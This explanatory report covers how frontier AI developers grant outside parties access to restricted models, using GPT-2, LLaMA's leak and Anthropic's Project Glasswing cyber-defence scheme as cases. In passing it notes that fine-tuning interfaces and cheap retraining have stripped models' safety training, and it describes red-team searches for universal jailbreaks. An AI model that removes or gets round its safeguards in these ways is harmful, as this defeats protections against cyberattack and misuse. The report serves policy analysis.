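# Rule-based and improvised access to powerful AI models for outside parties

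## What it means to give an outside party access to a restricted AI model

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build frontier AI models (those at or near the highest capability available at the time) do not always release a new model to everyone at once. Before a public release, or instead of one, a developer may give access to a small number of outside parties, such as a bank that wants to check its own software, a public agency, a university laboratory, or a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities. These parties get either a model that ordinary customers cannot use or a version with fewer restrictions than the one customers get. Sometimes a written procedure for granting access exists before anyone applies, and sometimes a developer or a government works out the terms for a single party.

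### Why a developer withholds a model

Computer security gives the clearest example. Some software mistakes let a stranger read files or run commands on someone else's machine. A model that reads code well enough to find such a flaw can help the programmer who will repair it or the thief who will use it, and finding the flaw takes the same work in either case. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, treats the problem as partly a matter of timing, since the defender gains if the repair comes before the attack.

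A developer can try to separate defensive from malicious use by looking at the request. It trains the model to refuse dangerous tasks, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns. These measures are called safeguards. They fall short in security work because a request to probe a server for weaknesses can look the same whether or not the person asking owns the server. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that screening for bad intent often depends on knowing who the user is and what the target is. Tight safeguards for everyone would obstruct defenders and loose ones would help attackers, so the developer checks users as well as requests and loosens the safeguards for parties that pass. This check, called vetting, covers an applicant's identity, purpose and security, and takes place before access begins. An access tier is a level of access with its own checks,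 permitted uses and safeguards.

Governments face the same difficulty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, observes that allied defenders need the same abilities that justify restricting a model. It recommends schemes that preserve defenders' access when general access closes.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute the closed releases of the time to both commercial concerns and growing worry about misuse. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can charge for access and makes the model harder for rivals to copy. Since both motives favour restricting access, an outsider will often struggle to tell which one led to the decision. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, name three drawbacks of withholding access: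 fewer useful applications, more concentrated control over AI, and delayed safety research.

### What a developer can grant, and what it can take back

The most limited access a developer can grant is answers through an online interface. A person types into a chat window, or a program sends requests through an API (an application programming interface, a connection between pieces of software), and the model runs on the developer's machines. Bucknall and Trager call this sampling, and they include refinements such as seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. The developer can monitor the traffic, slow it down, or close the account, which revokes access without the user's cooperation. But the developer cannot take back the output, so if the model has found a flaw, the user will still know about it. A user who collects enough answers can also train a second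 model to imitate the first, which Bucknall and Trager counted as a way for dangerous abilities to spread.

Outside parties use a version with fewer refusals through the same interface, but with some safeguards loosened or switched off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (questions and answers only), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box access (full access to them). Querying a model without refusals still counts as black-box access, because the user sees none of the internals. Yet the same paper warns that a malicious tester could use such a version for help with a cyberattack. Because these categories measure only how far a party can see into a model, the harm the party could do with it can increase sharply without a change in category.

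Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the outside party supplies, for instance to adapt a model to a rare language. It can also undo safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's fine-tuning interface. Because the altered model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can detect such an attack and withdraw the model. Published scales classify fine-tuning differently. Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access, while Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a taskforce report from the British security think tank RUSI, place it under grey-box. The term "grey-box access" in an agreement is therefore ambiguous unless the agreement also lists the permitted operations.

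Access to a model's internals goes deeper still. A researcher may read the numbers the model computes between question and answer, or change some of them to see what happens. Bucknall and Trager treat inspecting and modifying as separate, since a researcher can switch off one part of a model and learn from the effect without seeing the original values. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that offer some of these tools without handing over the model. The developer can close such a connection but can't take back what the researcher has already learned about the design. The scientists Bucknall and Trager interviewed were divided over how much such an interface could hide, and one thought it would inevitably reveal much of the architecture.

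The most extensive form of access is a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer. According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, cut users off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. It can do none of these with a downloaded copy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same point about monitoring, filters and bans on users. Refusal training remains in a downloaded copy because it is part of the weights, but a determined owner can remove it. Toh and Jain cite work that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A contract may require the recipient to delete the file, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing this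 or of finding out whether a second copy exists.

A developer can withdraw every kind of access on this list except the last, but the access stays open until someone does so. The main risks Hurel and colleagues list include access that continues after the authorised period ends and intruders who use an approved party's stolen credentials. Either can happen with an ordinary account that only allows questions and answers.

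### Access styles and access groups

Kembery and colleagues break any grant of access into three elements. The *model aspect* is what is offered, such as outputs, weights or training data. The *access style* is what the recipient may do with it, whether that is sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. The *access group* is who may do so. The paper lists company staff, governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and industry partners, the research community, and the general public.

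*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) presents access decisions as a grid, with four access styles across the top (chat, sampling through an API, fine-tuning through an API, and downloading the weights) and four outside groups down the side. In each cell, the developer records whether there is strong evidence that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether more research is needed, or whether there is evidence that the risks might outweigh the benefits. A company might then give a safety institute the weights, trusted researchers a fine-tuning interface and the public a chat window. The grid is attractive because it replaces one argument about whether a model should be "open" or "closed" with sixteen smaller ones that evidence could in principle settle.

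The table has no column for a version of the model with fewer refusals, the kind of access that matters most in security work. Its rows are also only categories, so a developer that has approved fine-tuning for "trusted auditors" must still decide whether a four-person firm it has never heard of is one. Bucknall and Trager warned in 2023 that any system of tiers would raise hard questions about who belongs in each tier and what counts as research.

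### Governed routes and improvised arrangements

A *governed access route* is a standing procedure with criteria, a named decision-maker, conditions and a means of review, all set before anyone knows who will apply. In an *improvised arrangement*, a developer or government grants, refuses or withdraws access on terms it sets for one party or one occasion, without a prior rule.

Rule-based and improvised access differ in when the terms are set. Rule-based access can still involve judgement in individual cases. Bucknall and Trager proposed a board, independent of the developer's own research, that would weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each outside project. Access through such a board would be rule-based if its criteria and procedure were in place before the first application arrived. A policy document is not enough to make access rule-based if the decisive part is missing. Kembery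 and Reed noted in 2024 that OpenAI's safety framework provided for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but lacked criteria for who counted as one. They called access decisions across the leading companies "ad hoc, opaque". In June 2026, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* still found the companies' standards fragmented and ad hoc.

Who decides on access, whether a rule set in advance governs the decision, and whether outsiders can read that rule are separate questions. A company can follow rules, a state can improvise, and a rule can be secret. RUSI illustrates the last point with two forms of state access. The European Union's AI Act, a published statute, sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand access to a model. A classified threshold for government access is also a rule set in advance, but outsiders cannot read it.

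Where there is no prior rule, the choice is whether to publish the terms of the single decision and the reasons for it. With that adjustment, all eight combinations are possible, as these invented examples show.

| | A company decides | A state decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior rule, public** | A developer posts its criteria and a ten-day deadline, and a named panel admits any hospital security team that meets them. | A statute opens a restricted biology model to licensed laboratories, and an agency publishes the licence conditions. |
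| **Prior rule, secret** | Staff score every applicant on the same internal form, which no applicant ever sees. | A ministry applies one classified checklist to every firm that asks. |
| **Case by case, public** | A chief executive opens a model to one water company for a month after a break-in, and publishes the agreement. | A minister orders a developer to admit the national grid operator and reads the order out in parliament. |
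| **Case by case, secret** | A sales director gives an old customer early use of a model under a confidential contract. | An official telephones a developer, asks it to drop one customer and gives no reason. |

A secret rule can still meet the definition of a governed route, because the criteria and the reviewer exist in advance. But the route is weak, since an applicant who cannot read a criterion cannot show that the decision-maker misapplied it, which makes review mostly ineffective.

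Who makes the decision also matters. Toh and Jain consider developers fast but unverified when they assign their own tiers, and statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They prefer a third option, an independent evaluation body. These differences are tendencies at most, since a minister can act overnight by order and a company committee can take months to decide on an application.

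### Reliable access

Whether a route is governed depends on its procedure, while reliable access depends on results, so one can exist without the other. A written procedure may take eight months and then admit an impostor, while a phone call may give the right hospital access by evening. *Reliable access* has four parts.

A good access process admits the right parties in a predictable time. Predictability is a weaker requirement than speed, since an organisation that knows the answer will take six weeks can plan around it. The time should be measured until the party can use the model, which may be well after approval. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Nine stated who could apply. In eight or nine, depending on how the coders read the terms, the documents did not establish a clear path from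 the award to the intended use without some further step by the researcher's university. Lavinda proposes measuring the time to first use as well as counting awards.

Vetting is meant to keep the wrong parties out, but Frontier Model Forum explains that it can fail because applicants can fabricate credentials, people change employers, legitimate organisations contain insiders with bad intentions, and manual checks do not scale. Stricter checks help, but they make prompt admission harder because small organisations may lack the staff to satisfy them. Wrongly excluding a party is also harder to notice than wrongly admitting one, since an impostor may eventually be exposed by misusing the model, while nobody has a record of a small clinic that read the requirements and never applied.

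Stable access survives changes of staff and politics. Access that depends on one employee knowing the applicant ends when that employee leaves, and access that depends on a minister's goodwill may end with an election. Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke each kind of access, partly because the governments and businesses that depend on a model need to know what to expect. A developer can still revoke stable access, but the outside party must have been able to know beforehand what would trigger revocation and how long the access was meant to last. Six of Lavinda's ten programmes stated no duration.

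Finally, someone can correct the decision if it is wrong. A wrongly refused applicant needs a way to appeal, but Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reported that few developers ran sufficient appeals processes for researchers whose accounts they had suspended. The developer also needs to be able to remove a party it wrongly admitted, and whether it can depends on the kind of access it gave. It can shut an account on the day it discovers the mistake, but it cannot take back a downloaded copy of the weights, so it has to vet the recipient correctly before sending one. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution with downloaded weights for this reason.

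## Two early cases: GPT-2 in stages (2019) and LLaMA by application (2023)

Well before the cases of 2026, developers gave selected outsiders models that were not available to the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and worked out the terms as it went. Meta, which owns Facebook, did it with LLaMA in 2023 and had an application procedure from the first day. Both are language models, which continue a piece of text by predicting the next word, and both are weak by present standards.

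### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold this version, along with the training data and training code, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It gave researchers a version about 8% of the size instead.

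OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers had the skill to rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The February announcement contained no schedule for larger versions and no programme for partners. OpenAI added both in May, when it revised its stance, according to an August report in MIT Technology Review. From then on, it released successively larger versions to everyone and shared those it still withheld with a few partners. OpenAI restated the sizes slightly during the year, and the table uses the later figures.

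| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Withheld versions shared with partners |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | none announced |
| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | none left |

With the May release, OpenAI also listed some of the factors it had considered, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar, what people were already doing with the small model, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It set no thresholds for these factors and said it remained uncertain about several of them. It invited researchers working on bias, publication norms and the detection of machine-written text to get in touch through an online form, but gave no criteria for choosing among those who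 replied.

By August there were four partners, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes each one's work. Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models, so that other organisations could reuse it.

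In one group of Cornell's subjects, 72% judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the altered models could produce propaganda for each. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time to work, but by November its own detector had reached only about 95%.

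OpenAI released the full model anyway, on 5 November according to Synced (2019), a technology news site. Part of the reasoning in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* rests on a second Cornell survey, which scored the credibility of each version's text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it. This argument is sound for the full model, but it takes the August release of the 774-million version as given. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could release much more capable models through a series of small increases, without ever considering whether the total increase was acceptable.

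The other main reason was that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. In a later submission to a US government inquiry into open models, OpenAI (2024) presented this as the deciding factor. The lack of known misuse is fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies and conceded at the time that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI said that it still kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case, although that plan dated only from May.

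A partner institution that depends on a developer for early access may hesitate to report something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it over an unflattering result. OpenAI itself publicised at least one unflattering result about GPT-2, the extremist propaganda, but outsiders would not know about any finding that a partner kept quiet.

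OpenAI improvised the access arrangement for GPT-2. It chose partners without published criteria and never said in advance which findings would stop the next release. But it published its reasons at each stage, and in August it said that partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans. The restriction ended with a public decision that outsiders could read and dispute. An improvised arrangement can therefore leave a usable record and come to a definite end. Because GPT-2 turned out not to be truly dangerous, it is unknown how well this arrangement would have handled a model that was.

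### LLaMA: one week from application form to leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) states that few researchers had the computing resources to study large language models, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and false information. The smaller versions needed far less computing power. Meta let approved researchers download the weights so that they could test and alter the model on their own machines.

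Applicants followed a link in the research paper to a form. Meta said it would decide case by case and would consider academic researchers; people affiliated with government, civil society or academic organisations; and industrial research laboratories anywhere in the world. Successful applicants accepted Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which allowed them to use the model only for non-commercial research and barred them from transferring their rights to anyone else. Meta could revoke the licence, though it could not recall the model file.

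LLaMA's application process was much closer to a governed access route than anything OpenAI had in February 2019. Meta had set the eligible groups, the conditions and the form before the first application arrived. But the announcement contained no deadline for decisions, no test for choosing among eligible applicants and no appeal. None of these gaps caused the leak that followed.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so shutting down one server cannot stop the spread. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. The year before, a smaller company, Stability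 AI, had first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. The statement did not specify whether an approved researcher had uploaded the files or someone had obtained them another way. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023), Meta also told the press that it would not give up its open research practices.

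At the same time, the company tried to have copies removed. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down a repository called llama-dl on grounds of copyright. Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Such a notice works on a company that has a legal department and a reason to comply, but it does little about a torrent. The application procedure had come to depend largely on good faith. Hugging Face's *llama-7b*, a page on the company's model-sharing site, offers the weights of the smallest LLaMA for download, with a request that only people approved by Meta use them.

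On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior member from the other party. They called the leak regrettable but predictable, and complained that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand. They also objected to the model's lack of safeguards, writing that LLaMA would compose a message in which someone poses as a person's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT would refuse to do.

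The letter contained nine numbered questions, with answers due by 15 June. Several went to the access procedure itself:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and by what criteria it had selected and vetted them
- whether it had assessed the chance that people other than the approved recipients would get the model, and what it had done to prevent this
- what it had done since the leak to limit the damage and to track how people were using the model
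- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment on Meta's own machines, and when it thought full access necessary
- whether it had a policy on which models should not be available to the public at all

Two further questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data in training. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*.

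Meta's next release was more open than the one the senators had questioned. In July, Meta (2023) offered the weights of Llama 2 free for both research and commercial use. The company argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the model and find its faults quickly. It had also commissioned outside testers to attack the model's chat versions, and it issued a policy on prohibited uses. Meta said in the same announcement that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA.

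Partly because of that number, better vetting would probably not have prevented a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that vetting reduced each recipient's chance of leaking the file to one in a thousand, independently of the others. With four recipients, roughly the scale of OpenAI's partnerships, the chance of at least one leak is 0.4%. With a thousand recipients, it is 63%. Because one leak is enough to make a model public, a developer that hands out downloadable copies has to keep the group very small or accept that this will eventually happen.

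The senators raised access through an API as an alternative, but acknowledged that some research and testing is harder to do on a closed system than with the full model. They also did not show that the leak had caused great harm. Their examples included people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. However, the application procedure kept the model within an approved group for only a week, and Meta could do nothing to restore that limit. The application form and licence governed who received the first copies but did not restrict anyone who received a later one.

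### From copies to hosted access

OpenAI had stopped releasing its best models well before LLaMA leaked. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: selling access would pay for its research, most organisations could not run models that large, and with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

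Hosting also let OpenAI make review a condition of access. Before a customer's application went live, staff asked who its users would be, how freely they could generate text and how the customer would handle misuse. The company said it would cut off uses such as harassment or spam. It still had to choose whom to admit. By September 2020, tens of thousands of people had applied to its programme for academic researchers, which was starting with a very small number and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

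In its comment to the government inquiry, OpenAI (2024) gave an example of how this control is useful. The company and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI argued that it could not have done so had the weights been public. OpenAI sells hosted access, so it had an interest in arguing this, but LLaMA's history supports the claim.

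The restricted frontier models of 2026 also run on the developer's or its partners' computers, so the developer can switch off access.

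## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: partners chosen by the company

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to the company, the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had chosen, for defensive use, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. These partners used the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they did not need a copy of the weights.

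### The launch

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners. Nine are technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, but the announcement does not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

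Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first.

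Partners could search their own code and open-source software for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (authorised mock attacks on a system). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, since the volunteers who maintain free software would have to deal with the flaws the model found. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

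For some months, companies could join Project Glasswing and use Anthropic's strongest model only by invitation. They could not apply, but maintainers of open-source software could, through an existing programme. Anthropic also announced a Cyber Verification Program, running by late May, in which security professionals could apply for looser safeguards on its less capable models.

Glasswing was improvised, though large and well funded. The announcement describes the kind of organisation Anthropic admitted, but it gives no test for choosing among candidates, no deadline and no appeal process. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might be best placed to host such work in the long term. Such a body would resemble the neutral board that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021.

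### The White House objection and the June expansion

By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The White House told the company it disagreed. The public learned of this from the press, including a report in The Edge Singapore that cited an anonymous official describing private conversations.

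The officials worried about both security and computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and others believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that the company was discussing further partners with the government. An organisation waiting among the 70 would have had no procedure for responding to either concern.

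On 2 June, five weeks after the objection, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) credits several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, but does not explain what had changed. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included firms in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic acknowledged the first group had not represented well. Each partner had to meet the company's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before using the model.

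It did contain the closest thing to a selection criterion that Anthropic had published so far. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. But Anthropic published this standard alongside the list of partners it had already chosen, so candidates could not use it to argue for a place in that round. It was also only partly useful for the next round, for which the company listed essential infrastructure, critical open-source software and safety testers as priorities.

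In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release of such abilities would need robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which the Glasswing partners received on the same day. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They redirect these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

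Considerable evidence supported the new safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none, though the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. But an organisation that planned its security work around the 2 June statement could hardly have predicted a general release seven days later.

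After the release, anyone outside Glasswing could buy most of the model's abilities for less than half the price of Mythos Preview. The remaining restrictions largely covered the security work for which Anthropic had set up Glasswing. Later in June, a US export-control order interrupted access to both models.

### What the partners found and what maintainers fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update with the same main title as the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, counted 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.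 The update gives no total for how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired.

The record for open-source software is more complete because Anthropic searched more than 1,000 projects itself and tracked what happened to the findings. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model was more reliable at identifying flaws than at rating their severity.

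Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). The company said this was because many reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws, about one in eight, had been repaired. This count is not directly comparable with the May figure because it covers all severities and all Claude models and includes some reports that no outside firm had checked. Still, it shows that reports were continuing to arrive far faster than known repairs.

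Access does more good when the organisation admitted can fix the flaws it finds. Another organisation searching open-source code would add to a queue that volunteers already cannot clear. In the three weeks after Anthropic opened Claude Security, a scanning product, to business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, which suggests that a company outside Glasswing could already find and fix many of its own flaws.

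### Whether the model was dangerous enough to withhold

Critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several security tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. An attacker needs to find a flaw before building an exploit, which is a working method of attack, such as an input that makes a program run the attacker's commands.

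On exploits, Epoch combined the results of about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch thinks the two models had looked equally capable partly because some testers used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on some older tests.

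Epoch was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws in public records across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model may explain the rise, but the partners had also just received up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

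The practical improvement may have been in sorting potential flaws. Epoch found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false positives. Another person quoted there found that it needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which would help unskilled attackers as much as unskilled defenders.

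The evidence is therefore stronger for the skill Anthropic wanted to keep from attackers than for the one it wanted to give defenders, which supports withholding the model. Epoch concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The same evidence means that outsiders lost somewhat less by being excluded than the headline figures suggest, since they could find many flaws with models already on sale. However, they would have more false alarms to check, which is hardest for small organisations with one or two security staff.

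### Public bodies that had to ask

Anthropic's launch announcement offered to help local, state and federal representatives in the United States, but it gave no procedure for public agencies to get access to the model. An agency's access depended on its existing contacts and on what its own government allowed.

Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview as a tester with an established role. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no comparable position. The institute had tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and it reported a marked improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. According to Epoch, the model completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

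Some weeks after the launch, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, which mentions this, also describes how OpenAI had written to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to offer access to a model of its own. At the end of May, Commission officials arranged to visit San Francisco to ask for Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, nearly eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, making it the first EU agency to be offered a place, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported.

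The offer did not give the EU access. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that the two sides were still negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The export-control order followed. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order had just ended, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations.

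Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing the model in September, for defensive use only. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. An insider told reporters that the British institute had not received it either, so early access to one model did not guarantee access to the next.

Anthropic caused only part of this delay. It took almost eight weeks to make an offer, but the EU also needed time to work out secure terms, and the American export order stopped everything for a while. Standing terms could not have overridden that order, but they might have shortened the negotiation, because questions about data and access to government systems will come up with any foreign public agency.

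Pisonero Hernández noted in June, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the European Commission could demand access to AI models under the AI Act from 2 August. That power is for supervising the companies that supply models, so an agency that wants to search its own networks for flaws may still need the developer's agreement. The Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

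American agencies' problem was different and began before the launch. Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon had broken down over the use of Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. A judge later called these actions "arbitrary and capricious".

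By mid-April the White House was nevertheless discussing using Mythos inside the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed colleagues about safeguards for a possible modified version. But the White House budget office was studying the model and had no plan to let agencies use it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). At the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply-chain label, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

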